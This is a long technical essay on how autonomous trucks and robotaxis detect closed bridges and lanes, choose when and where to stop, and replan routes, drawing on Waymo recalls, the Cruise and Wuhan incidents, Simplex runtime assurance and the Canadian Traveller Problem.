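Railways have had automatic detection for over a century, but an accident near Mobile, Alabama, shows that a working detector can miss an impassable bridge. In the early hours of 22 September 1993, the pilot of a towboat pushing barges through fog turned by mistake into a side channel called Big Bayou Canot. A barge struck a railway bridge and pushed it about a metre out of line. About eight minutes later, Amtrak's Sunset Limited hit the displaced bridge at about 70 mph and plunged into the water, killing 47 people.

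The signals at Big Bayou Canot showed clear before the derailment because a barge had bent the rails without breaking them, the NTSB found in its 1994 report. The signals depended on a track circuit, in which a weak current flows along one rail, through a relay and back along the other rail. When a train is present, its wheels and axles short-circuit the rails, the relay loses its current and the signal turns red. A broken rail usually has the same effect, but the bent rails still carried the current.

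The track circuit had worked properly. Railway engineers regard it as a model of fail-safe design, because a cut wire or a dead battery also turns the signal red. But it measures whether the rails conduct electricity, and everyone relied on it as evidence that a train could cross. That inference had nearly always been correct, since few things move a bridge a metre sideways without breaking its rails.

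The driver could not have made up for this by looking ahead. If a passenger train brakes at 1 m/s², a plausible value for hard braking, it needs about 490 m to stop from 70 mph, which is farther than anyone could see in fog. Railways can detect such damage directly. They have long used trackside wires on slopes where rocks fall. A rockslide breaks the wires, which sets the signals to stop. A sensor on the bridge's supports could likewise set the signals to stop if a span were displaced.

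The truck's designer can make the same mistake with a data feed. If the city's "open" status for the north bridge comes from a switch on the barrier arm, it shows only that the arm is up. If an inspector finds a cracked support but has to look for the key to the barrier, the status will stay "open" until the arm comes down.

### Waymo's recalls: what the cars detected and what they did

A truck that detects a closure may still drive into it. Four recalls by Waymo, all for software in vehicles it owns, show why designers have to examine detection and decision separately. The filings are Waymo's own account of what went wrong, and the row for November is based on press reports of the filing.

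| Filing | Vehicles | What the cars did | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | Detection or response |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for flood water but did not stop | Response |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | Recognition, priorities or both |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | Recognition, at least in part |

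The 2025 recall began with an NHTSA investigation a year earlier. The agency cited seven collisions with chains or gates between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo later reported nine more, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Nobody was hurt. Waymo attributed the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded. This wording is too broad for an outside engineer to tell whether the cars needed better sensors, better recognition or a different rule for braking. Waymo had finished updating the fleet by 26 December 2024, more than four months before it decided on the recall, and reported that the new software significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions.

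The flood case makes it easier to tell detection from decision. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). At 40 mph, a car needs about 41 m to stop on a dry road by the formula above, and about 73 m if the wet surface halves its braking. The filing does not say how far away the car detected the water, so late detection may have been part of the problem. But Waymo defined the defect as slowing without stopping after the water had been detected, which suggests a fault in the decision to keep going.

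Slowing down for water is usually right, because most water on roads is shallow and a car that stopped for every puddle would be useless in the rain. It is wrong for a flood, but the sensors cannot easily tell a flood from a puddle. Waymo's interim remedy avoided the need to distinguish them by using weather information and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher flood risk. This again depends on advance data, with its delays. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that in May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the first restrictions had not been wide enough.

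The June recall mixes the two kinds of failure. Waymo first reported the defect on 12 June and amended its filing on 2 July, according to NHTSA's (2026) letter acknowledging the recall. In the Phoenix events of 11 and 19 April, the cars did not recognise the ramp-closure signs. For the Bay Area events of 18 May, Waymo said that the software failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

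Waymo did not name those other hazards. One might be a car braking hard ahead while the next lane, closed off by cones, is empty. A planner that scores each path by its chance of a collision may choose the closed lane because it is empty. Better recognition of cones would not help if the planner gave them too little weight. Waymo changed both the recognition and the weighting. Its remedy also makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, and gives remote assistants more ability to help it out.

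Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June all its driverless vehicles had the new software. Its cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Citing the state's account, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November, which CBS News places on US Route 101 near Burlingame. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped commercial freeway trips everywhere. Waymo filed the recall on 19 November while still working on a remedy, and knew of no collisions or injuries in these events, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes,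 manual traffic control*.

Waymo's cars failed to recognise that lanes marked by cones, patrol cars and construction vehicles were closed, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. The newspaper reports that on 6 November Waymo restricted where its cars could operate to keep them out of closed lanes, but the three incidents of 9 November still happened. Waymo tightened the limits again over the next two days.

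The June software was plainly not enough, but it is impossible to tell from these numbers whether it helped. Waymo's filing for June lists 13 cars or events in April and May and mentions others without counting them, compared with 11 incidents in the autumn. Nobody outside the company knows how many closures its cars passed correctly in either period, or how much freeway driving they did. A fleet that meets twice as many closures and makes the same number of mistakes has improved, so anyone judging such a system needs to know how many closures it has met as well as how many it has entered.

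### The cost of false alarms

Vehicles that stopped at the slightest sign of a closure would avoid all of these incidents, but they would stop constantly, and sudden stops cause accidents too. Regulators also treat needless braking as a safety defect. In 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars because a software fault could trigger false collision warnings or unexpected emergency braking.

Because closures are rare, even an accurate detector can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a fleet of delivery trucks approaches bridges 10,000 times a day, and on average the bridge is closed on one of those approaches. The trucks' detector recognises 99% of closed bridges and raises a false alarm at one open bridge in 1,000. On a typical day it produces about ten false alarms and one correct one, so when an alarm goes off, the chance that the bridge is closed is about 9%.

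Whether 9% is enough to stop for depends on what each mistake costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the way is closed, $L$ the expected loss from driving on if it is, and $C$ the expected cost of stopping if it isn't. Stopping is the better choice when $pL > (1-p)C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}.$$

On a quiet approach road, a needless stop delays the truck by a few minutes. If $L$ is a thousand times $C$, the truck should stop whenever $p$ exceeds about 0.1%, and 9% is well above that. On a busy freeway, a sudden stop may cause a rear-end collision. If $L$ is only ten times $C$, the threshold rises to 9.1%, and the same alarm no longer justifies stopping. Changing a single weight can therefore reverse the decision even when the sensors detect the same thing, and the mistaken priorities in Waymo's June filing may have worked in a similar way.

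A second source of evidence helps most if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose the city's feed also lists the bridge as closed, and the feed is a hundred times more likely to list a bridge as closed when it is closed than when it is open. If the feed's errors are independent of the detector's, the probability that the bridge is closed rises from 9% to about 91%. Ten more camera images of the same puddle add much less, because whatever misled the software in the first image probably misleads it in the others.

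The truck can also slow down without stopping. This causes little delay if the alarm is false, and if the gap is real, the sensors can resolve it far better before the truck has to decide whether to stop. At 20 m/s the truck needs 50 m to stop, and a 10 m gap at that distance spans 0.38°. At 10 m/s it needs only 15 m, and the gap at that distance spans about 3°, eight times as much.

Slowing down is not enough by itself. The car at the flooded road in April also slowed down, and then drove on. The truck's designer can set a last point at which the truck can still stop before the bridge, and require evidence by then that the way is open. Without that evidence, the truck stops, even if its software rates the bridge as more likely open than closed.

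## Choosing when, where and how to stop

If nothing confirms that the north bridge is open, the truck stops. Long before the trip, its designers choose when, where and how it will stop. Depending on their choices, the truck may stand for seconds or hours, in a lay-by or a traffic lane, with its motor disconnected or ready to pull away.

### Stop categories

The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop by what happens to the motors' power. In a category 0 stop, the motors lose power at once, and the moving parts coast or brake mechanically. In a category 1 stop, the motors keep their power until they have brought the machine to a halt, and then lose it. In a category 2 stop, they stay powered after the halt, so the machine can move again immediately. An emergency stop button must trigger a category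 0 or 1 stop, because someone's hand may be in the machinery.

The commission wrote the standard for machinery, so for vehicles the categories are only an analogy, but a useful one.

| Category | Machine tool | Truck | Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Suits a small drill; a heavy spindle would coast for too long | Unsuitable at speed, because the truck may lose its power steering | Suits an emergency, because the brakes apply when air pressure drops and the rails do the steering |
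| 1 | Suits a heavy spindle, which its motor can slow faster than friction can | Suits a stop after a collision | Suits an evacuation, when people may walk beside the train |
| 2 | Suits a pause between cuts, with the motor holding the tool in place | Suits a wait at a barrier, where a fire engine may need to get past | Suits a red signal or a station |

An emergency stop for a train can therefore be very crude, but a truck needs working steering and controlled braking until it has stopped. Whether it should then stay ready to move depends on why it stopped. The stop categories apply only to the drive motors, so hazard lights, cameras and the radio should keep their power in all three.

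### A simple backup and the last chance to use it

The software that drives the truck is too complex for anyone to prove that it will always stop in time. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which does not need such a proof. An advanced controller normally drives, and a backup controller that is simple enough for engineers to verify runs alongside it. The truck's backup might only follow the lane and brake. A monitor checks many times a second whether the backup could still stop the truck safely, and switches control to the backup just before it no longer could. Engineers call this general approach runtime assurance. In a 2001 article, Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller used the older and better understood control laws of the Boeing 747.

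A state is recoverable if the backup controller can bring the truck from it to an acceptable stop without hitting anything or entering a section that may be closed. The monitor lets the advanced controller continue only if every state the truck could reach before the next check is recoverable. Otherwise, it switches to the backup while the truck is still in a recoverable state.

For a truck approaching a bridge, let $d$ be the distance to the last point where it may stand, $v$ its speed, $T$ the time until the next check, and $u$ the highest speed it could reach by then. As before, $t$ is the delay before the brakes take hold and $a$ the deceleration. The advanced controller may keep control as long as

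$$d \geq \frac{v+u}{2}\,T + ut + \frac{u^2}{2a}.$$

The first term is the distance the truck could cover before the next check if the advanced controller wrongly accelerated all the way. The other two together are the distance it would need to stop from the speed it had then reached.

Suppose the truck is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), can accelerate at 1 m/s², and has a delay of 0.5 s. If the monitor checks every 0.1 s and the truck brakes gently at 2 m/s², the monitor has to switch about 66 m before the stopping point. Firm braking at 5 m/s² reduces this distance to 32 m. With gentle braking, checking only once a second increases it to about 88 m.

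The choice of stopping point matters more than any of these numbers. Suppose the last lay-by before the bridge is at km 5.6, and the road has no shoulder after it. If the monitor only has to keep the truck off the bridge at km 6, it can wait until km 5.93 to switch, and the truck will stop in its lane. If the truck has to stop in the lay-by, the monitor must switch by about km 5.53, ignoring the extra distance needed to steer in. The bridge is then 470 m away, well beyond the range at which the truck's sensors can recognise a barrier, so the truck needs recent confirmation from the city's feed that the bridge is open before it passes the lay-by. Without that confirmation, the designer has to choose between stopping trucks in the lay-by on days when the bridge is open and stopping them in the lane on the rare days when it is closed.

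Simplex does not solve the problem of stale data, so the monitor needs evidence other than the advanced controller's map. The proof that the backup works also depends on assumptions about tyre grip, load and brake condition.

Engineers disagree about how separate the backup should be from the main driving system. Brettin and colleagues propose a dedicated system used only to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. They acknowledge that this departs from ISO 23793-1, the international standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, which makes the manoeuvre a function of the automated driving system. The main system usually has the best picture of the surroundings, which favours letting it choose where to stop. But it is a poor backup when it has failed or is outside its operational design domain.

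### Ranking the places to stop

Where the truck should stop depends both on how dangerous each place is and on how much driving it takes to get there.

| Place | What the truck still has to do | Danger after it has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | Drive several kilometres through ordinary traffic | Hardly any, and staff are on hand |
| Exit to a side road or rest area | Drive perhaps a kilometre and turn off | Little, if there is room for a truck |
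| Shoulder or lay-by | Drive up to a few hundred metres and perhaps change lanes | Traffic passes close by, and soft ground may not hold the truck |
| Its own lane | Brake and follow the lane | Traffic approaches from behind, and ambulances may not get past |

Reaching the safest places takes the most driving, so a sensible rule is to choose the safest place the truck can reach with whatever still works. When the truck meets a closed bridge, all its systems still work, so it can turn round or drive to the depot. A designer who makes it wait in the lane is treating missing information like a mechanical breakdown. A truck that has lost its forward sensors, however, may have no better choice than to stop in its own lane.

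ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the first part of ISO 23793, covers two kinds of stop in the lane. In a straight stop, the vehicle brakes without steering to follow the road. In an in-lane stop, it also steers to stay in its lane, which matters on any bend.

SAE International treats stopping in the lane as one "failure mitigation strategy", used when a vehicle cannot properly reach a minimal risk condition. Manufacturers in California must now describe both their failure mitigation strategies and their minimal risk conditions, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The same rules opened the state's roads to driverless vehicles over 10,001 pounds, and many stopping places that suit a car will be too short or too narrow for them.

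### Staying in the lane or creeping to the shoulder

A truck with a damaged sensor may still be able to creep to the shoulder at walking pace. This exposes people to a short, unusual risk now in exchange for a lower risk during the wait. Let $q$ be the probability of a collision while creeping and $h$ the harm it would do. Let $r_l$ and $r_s$ be the chances per minute that another vehicle hits the stationary truck in the lane and on the shoulder, $H$ the harm of such a crash, and $W$ the length of the wait in minutes. As long as the probabilities are small, creeping does less expected harm when

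$$qh + r_s W H < r_l W H, \quad\text{or}\quad W > \frac{qh}{(r_l - r_s)H}.$$

In this example, which uses illustrative figures, a fast crash from behind counts as 100 units of harm and a scrape at walking pace as 20. Creeping to the shoulder carries a 1 in 200 chance of a scrape. The chance of being hit from behind is 1 in 1,000 per minute in the lane and 1 in 20,000 per minute on the shoulder. Creeping is then the better choice if the wait will last longer than about a minute.

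| Situation | Expected harm in the lane | Expected harm of creeping to the shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 30 seconds | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Wait of 30 minutes | 3.0 | 0.25 |
| Wait of 2 hours | 12 | 0.70 |
| Wait of 30 minutes, and a person may be under the truck | 3.0 | About 50 |

In the last row, the software estimates a 5% chance that the truck has run somebody over, and dragging a person counts as 1,000 units. Creeping would then be worthwhile only after almost nine hours, and someone should have looked under the truck by then.

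A designer therefore needs to estimate how long a stopped vehicle will wait for help. San Francisco's transport officials wrote, in a letter quoted by the California State Assembly, that unplanned stops by driverless cars there lasted from minutes to hours. The formula leaves out the harm to people who cannot get past, such as a patient in an ambulance. On a busy road, counting that harm would further favour stopping on the shoulder.

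### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her too and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

In its recall filing the following month, which covered 950 vehicles, Cruise said that after some collisions its software made the car pull over out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is usually right after a minor side impact because it clears the lane, but in this case it did far more harm than blocking the lane would have.

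In industrial terms, the car made a category 2 stop after a collision that called for category 1. Its drive motors stayed under the control of software that did not recognize that the woman was underneath. A truck's designer can guard against this by making the truck cut its drive power after any collision in which the software cannot rule out a person under the vehicle, and stay put until someone at the scene has checked. This rule does not depend on the software recognizing the person correctly. On a fast road it will sometimes leave a truck stopped in the lane after it has hit a traffic cone, a drawback the designer has to accept.

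### Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the internet company Baidu, began to stop in the middle of roads across Wuhan, in central China. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), and AP (2026) reported that more than 100 cars had halted. Some stood in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing, and the stalled cars led to several rear-end collisions, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). Police reported no injuries.

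*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an account from Lu Guanggu, a passenger whose taxi stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. The doors opened, but Lu stayed inside because of the heavy traffic passing the car. About half an hour after he began trying to reach customer service, an automated voice in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. The trip, which normally takes about 20 minutes, took nearly two hours.

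Nobody has officially explained the cause, though police mentioned a system malfunction. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many simultaneous stops pointed more to a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central system than to a fault in the driving software. In July, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, stated as fact that a lost connection had triggered the minimal risk strategy and made the cars stop where they were. But later that month, The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause.

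Lu's car pulled off the main carriageway once its SOS system had responded, so by then it was able to drive. If it had also been able to drive when it stopped, it stopped in the lane because of its rules. Zhu argued that cars in this situation should ideally pull over to the roadside. The illustrative figures above support this, since for a two-hour wait, staying in the lane does about 17 times as much expected harm as creeping to the shoulder.

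Cars also wait longer for help when a whole fleet stops at once, because the operator has a limited number of crews. Suppose a crew takes 15 minutes to reach and move one car. A single stranded car waits 15 minutes, but if 100 cars stop together and the operator has ten crews, the average wait is over 80 minutes and the last cars wait two and a half hours. A lane stop that a designer judged acceptable for one car, assuming quick help, becomes several times more dangerous when the whole fleet does it. Anyone who approves such a stop should therefore ask which single fault could trigger it across the fleet. The same question applies to the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, which halted many Waymo cars.

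Before the outage, Chinese regulators had begun to address where a car should stop. In February, the industry ministry published draft rules for Level 3 cars whose drivers do not respond to a request to take over. The car's response could include moving itself to a place where it does not hinder traffic, according to Caixin Global's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026). After Wuhan, the draft of the mandatory national standard submitted for approval in June contained a more specific requirement that the car handle the situation with its own systems when the connection is unstable or remote help fails, according to 凤凰网. The authorities approved the standard on 30 July. It requires an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver, the ministry announced in 法治网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). That should rule out stopping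 in the fast lane of a ring road because the car has lost its connection.

### Whether stopping reduces risk

In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) challenge the reasoning behind the minimal risk condition. They say designers assume that a vehicle that moves less is less likely to have an accident. This is true of collisions a vehicle causes by driving into things, but the reasoning also assumes that everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle, and on many roads they cannot. The drivers behind the stopped vehicle, the police officer who has to move it and the ambulance crew that cannot get through are left to deal with the problem.

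They support this with a table of eleven incidents from 2022 to 2026. In San Francisco's North Beach in 2023, about ten driverless taxis stopped at the same time in the lanes of narrow streets. During severe weather in Austin, Texas, several cars pulled over as designed but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In Austin in March 2026, a car stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle on its way there.

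These incidents prove that a stop can do harm, but not that stopping makes roads more dangerous overall. Two of the eleven entries describe cars that should have stopped but drove through emergency scenes or away from police officers. Tandon and colleagues also count the Cruise accident as a harmful stop, although the dragging happened when the car moved again. They acknowledge that their sample is small and that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently. Nobody reports the stops that prevented a crash, so the table cannot show how often stopping was right.

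Crash statistics have a similar weakness. The California State Assembly cites a study in which 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. This high share may mean that the vehicles brake when the drivers behind them do not expect it, or that they have few crashes of other kinds.

California's new rules may produce better figures. Companies must report each "immobilization", a stop in an active lane after which somebody has to retrieve or drive the vehicle. The report gives the speed limit, the length of the stop in minutes, and whether the vehicle blocked emergency services or stood on rail tracks. It also records whether several vehicles from the same manufacturer stopped at once, which would have identified an event like the one in Wuhan immediately.

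Defenders of the plain stop can reply that engineers can verify it far more thoroughly than continued driving. A truck that brakes at 2 m/s² from 15 m/s stops after 7.5 seconds. The outcome depends mainly on its speed, its load, the gradient and the grip of the road. Ten values for each give 10,000 combinations, and a simulator can run them all. Pulling over also depends on the width of the shoulder, the gaps in the next lane, cyclists on the inside and parked cars. Ten values for each of these bring the total to 100 million, and the software also has to recognise all four correctly. Other drivers can also predict a vehicle more easily if it always does the same thing. Brettin and colleagues give some support to the case for a plain stop, suggesting that limiting a system to reaching a minimal risk condition could make it easier to develop.

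But engineers who verify a stop may find that it is dangerous. In an earlier study, several of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven vehicle that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard it braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and concluded that stopping this way was unsafe under their assumptions. BSI Flex 1886, a British standard on remotely operated vehicles, also calls a straight-line stop "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios".

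The argument from verification also applies only to the 7.5 seconds of braking. The truck may then stand in the lane for two hours, and what happens in that time depends on other drivers, whose behaviour no engineer can verify. This hardly matters on a quiet street with help nearby, and the simple stop is a good choice there. On an elevated ring road at night, however, most of the risk comes after the truck has stopped. A designer can keep the simple stop as a last resort, when its simplicity is most useful, and still require the truck to reach a shoulder or an exit whenever it can.

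### Driving only where an acceptable stop exists

Designers can avoid much of this dilemma by keeping vehicles off roads where they would have nowhere to stop. For vehicles with remote operators, Brettin and colleagues propose letting the operator guide or drive only where the vehicle could still carry out a proper minimal risk manoeuvre by itself if the connection failed. A lost connection is then only an inconvenience, because the vehicle can still stop acceptably without it. Other researchers have proposed limiting such vehicles to areas with good network coverage, but no one can guarantee a radio connection everywhere.

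This would make the operating area smaller. Companies could no longer rely on remote help for every situation a vehicle's own software cannot handle, as some would like to. Brettin and colleagues suggest possible exceptions for people in imminent danger, natural disasters and war zones, where driving without a reliable fallback may still be better than leaving someone behind.

The same principle applies to the delivery truck. Some sections of its route, such as bridges, tunnels and railway crossings, have no acceptable stopping place. The truck should enter one only if it can finish the section without outside help and has evidence that the far end is clear. Under this rule, Baidu would have had to show that a car without a connection could reach the next exit on Wuhan's elevated roads, or else keep its cars off those roads.

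By early August, Apollo Go was running again in three Wuhan districts, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Unnamed industry insiders said in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) that the restarted service kept mostly to simpler suburban roads and avoided the busiest main roads. This choice of roads would reduce the danger of another mass stop, but Baidu has not said whether that was the reason for it.

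Road builders can also add places to stop. *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles* (García García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a road design problem and discusses safe stopping areas outside the main roadway, in addition to existing service and rest areas. The maximum distance between these areas depends on the vehicles. If a failing truck can run on its backup for three minutes at 5 m/s, it can cover 900 m, so a truck that fails just after passing one lay-by needs another within 900 m.

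## Planning another route or another destination

Stopping short of the north bridge keeps the truck safe but does not get the goods across the river. If the truck detects the closure only on arrival and no road links the two routes, it has to drive the 6 km back to the depot and then 16 km over the south bridge. The trip is then 6 + 6 + 16 = 28 km, compared with 16 km if a dispatcher had known about the closure and sent the truck south at once. If the news reaches the truck after $x$ km and it turns back there, it drives $16 + 2x$ km in total, so each kilometre it drives before turning back adds two kilometres to the trip.

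### Whether to try the short route first

Let $p$ be the probability that the north bridge is closed when the truck gets there. Trying it first costs 10 km if it is open and 28 km if it is closed, an average of

$$10(1-p) + 28p = 10 + 18p.$$

The southern route is 16 km either way, provided the south bridge is open. Trying the north bridge first is therefore shorter on average only if $10 + 18p < 16$, which means $p < 1/3$.

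One third is a generous threshold because the formula counts only distance. Suppose the truck has no room to turn at the barrier and waits an hour for help, which its owner considers as bad as 40 km of extra driving. A failed attempt then counts as 68 km instead of 28, and the threshold falls to about 10%. The threshold also applies only to driving up to the bridge to look, and crossing still requires evidence that the bridge is open.

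At $p = 1/3$, checking before departure would save an average of 4 km. Both plans average 16 km, but a truck that received reliable news before leaving would take the north bridge two times in three and the south bridge otherwise, and would average 12 km.

Once the truck is at the barrier, it can also wait for the north bridge to reopen. At 40 km/h, the remaining 22 km of the detour take 33 minutes, while the last 4 km over the bridge take 6. Waiting is quicker if the bridge reopens in less than 27 minutes, so an expected reopening time in the city's feed would help the planner choose.

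### The Canadian Traveller Problem

Soon after a flood, there may be no way to estimate $p$. The Canadian Traveller Problem, which the computer scientists Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced in 1991, doesn't require such estimates. A traveller with a complete map wants to reach a destination, but some roads are blocked, and the traveller discovers each blockage only on reaching it. The problem is supposedly named after drivers in Canada who find roads blocked by snow.

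Researchers judge a strategy by its competitive ratio. *Tight asymptotic competitive ratio for the Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted grids* (2026) defines this as the distance the traveller covers divided by the shortest distance possible for someone who knew every blockage from the start. For the truck that finds the north bridge closed, the ratio is 28/16 = 1.75.

If at most $k$ roads are blocked, no deterministic strategy can guarantee a ratio below $2k+1$ on every map. Westphal proved this in 2009, according to *The Canadian Traveller Problem on outerplanar graphs* (2024). He also found a strategy that achieves this bound, called BACKTRACK in *Canadian Traveller Problem with Predictions* (2022). The traveller takes the shortest route and, at each blockage, returns to the start and takes the shortest route that avoids all the blockages found so far.

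BACKTRACK never tries a route longer than the shortest open one, since it would have chosen the open one first. A failed attempt, out and back, therefore adds at most twice the length of the shortest open route. With $k$ failed attempts and one successful trip, the total distance is at most $2k+1$ times that length. For a single closed bridge, the limit is 3 times. The truck's ratio of 1.75 is well below that because the barrier is only 6 km along the shorter route.

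The ratio reaches its limit of 3 when the routes are equally long and the barrier is at the end. Suppose two bridges are each 16 km from the depot, right beside the warehouse, and one is closed. Any fixed rule for choosing between them will sometimes pick the closed one, and the truck then drives 16 + 16 + 16 = 48 km. If the planner tosses a coin, the truck drives 16 km half the time and 48 km half the time, an average of 32 km, or twice the best route. Westphal showed that no randomised strategy can guarantee an average ratio below $k+1$, according to *Canadian Traveller Problems in Temporal Graphs* (2024).

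A traffic feed may improve the worst case only slightly. *Canadian Traveller Problem with Predictions* considers a traveller who has a forecast of which roads are blocked. If the forecast may contain one error and there are $k \geq 3$ blockages, the best deterministic guarantee improves from $2k+1$ to $2k-1$ times the length of the shortest open route. With a single blockage it stays at 3, because one error can hide the only blocked road.

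Finding the best strategy for a particular map is much harder than following BACKTRACK. A complete strategy has to cover every combination of discoveries, and 20 doubtful roads have over a million combinations of open and closed. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed that determining a strategy with a given ratio is PSPACE-complete when the number of roads that might be blocked is not fixed. Nobody has a fast method for any PSPACE-complete problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Bar-Noy and Schieber found that for a fixed $k$, the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the map. If at most two of the 20 roads are closed, only 211 combinations remain.

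Some maps also allow better guarantees. *The Canadian Traveller Problem on outerplanar graphs* gives a strategy for maps whose roads all have the same length and whose junctions all lie on the outer edge. Its ratio is 9 however many roads are blocked. Few cities have this layout, and the ratio is better than $2k+1$ only when at least five roads are blocked.

Minimising the worst-case ratio can make a planner avoid a shorter route that is almost always open. If only the north bridge can ever close, sending every truck south has a worst-case ratio of 16/10 = 1.6, which is better than 1.75. A planner that minimises the ratio would therefore never use the north bridge, even if it closed only once in ten years. If either bridge might be closed, trying the north bridge first has the lower ratio. With the south bridge at km 9, a truck that tried it first and found it closed would drive 9 + 9 + 10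 = 28 km when 10 km would have been enough, a ratio of 2.8. Average distance is a better guide for everyday closures, and the worst-case guarantee is more useful after a flood or an earthquake, when old closure statistics no longer apply.

### Replanning from where the truck stands

Most navigation software plans the shortest route from the vehicle's present position, using the map as corrected so far, instead of returning to the start. This is usually more sensible than BACKTRACK, but it can go badly wrong, for example if the map shows two more crossings upstream of the north bridge and both are also closed.

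| Closure just found | Driven so far | Next crossing upstream | Back to the depot and south |
|---|---|---|---|
| North bridge | 6 km | 20 km to the warehouse | 22 km to the warehouse |
| Second crossing | 25 km | 40 km to the warehouse | 41 km to the warehouse |
| Third crossing | 64 km | None | 80 km to the warehouse |

At each barrier, the next crossing looks slightly closer than the detour through the depot, so the truck keeps going upstream. It arrives after 144 km, nine times the length of the best route, while BACKTRACK would have needed 28 km. According to *The Covering Canadian Traveller Problem Revisited* (2023), Xu and colleagues proved that the distance travelled under such a greedy strategy, relative to the best route, can grow exponentially with the number of blockages. A simple safeguard is to limit how far a truck may go on unconfirmed roads before it must return to a route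 someone has checked.

Computing a new route is fast. A widely used method, D* Lite, searches backwards from the destination and stores the distance from each junction to it. *Static and Dynamic Path Planning Using Incremental Heuristic Search* (2018) explains that the method suits a moving vehicle because these distances stay valid as the starting point changes. When a road closes, D* Lite recalculates only the distances that the closure affects.

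For the truck, D* Lite stores 4 km for the north bridge, 7 km for the south bridge and 10 km for the depot. Once the truck reports the barrier, the repair runs as follows:

1. The north bridge's 4 km depended on the closed road, so the program discards it.
2. The depot's 10 km ran over the north bridge, so the program discards that too. If it kept the old figure, it might send the truck to the depot only to turn round and come back.
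3. The program recalculates the depot's distance over the south bridge as 9 + 7 = 16 km.
4. A truck at the barrier must first return to the depot, so its distance becomes 6 + 16 = 22 km.

The south bridge's 7 km never changes, and on a real map most junctions' distances don't change either. *On dynamic multi-agent pathfinding methods* (2026) calls a junction "locally inconsistent" when its stored distance no longer matches the best distance through its neighbours, and the program only has to reprocess these junctions. In a small example in *Lazy Incremental Search for Efficient Replanning with Bounded Suboptimality Guarantees* (2022), D* Lite checked 1,255 road sections for its first route and only 82 after a change. A variant called GD*, which puts off checking a section until the result matters, checked only 4 after the change, but it processed 18 junctions where D* Lite processed 7. GD*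 is attractive when each check is slow, for example because the truck has to ask a city server whether a bridge can take its weight.

The savings shrink when the change is close to the destination, since many stored distances then depend on it. After a large change, such as a flood that closes thirty roads, it can be quicker to start again, and *Static and Dynamic Path Planning Using Incremental Heuristic Search* notes that systems commonly abandon the repair if it takes too long. D* Lite finds the shortest route on the map it has, so if the map doesn't show that the crossings are closed, it will lead the truck upstream from one closed crossing to the next, as any other planner would.

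### Detours that a vehicle may not or cannot take

A vehicle can get stuck even when its planner finds a detour within milliseconds. On the evening of 16 April 2024, seven driverless Waymo taxis returning to their depot in San Francisco met a road closure. Waymo said the only way around was a freeway (The Washington Times, 2024). The cars stopped and blocked other drivers, and a roadside team cleared the road within 30 minutes. SFist (2024) reported six cars, which first blocked traffic near an on-ramp to US Route 101 and then pulled onto a closed road.

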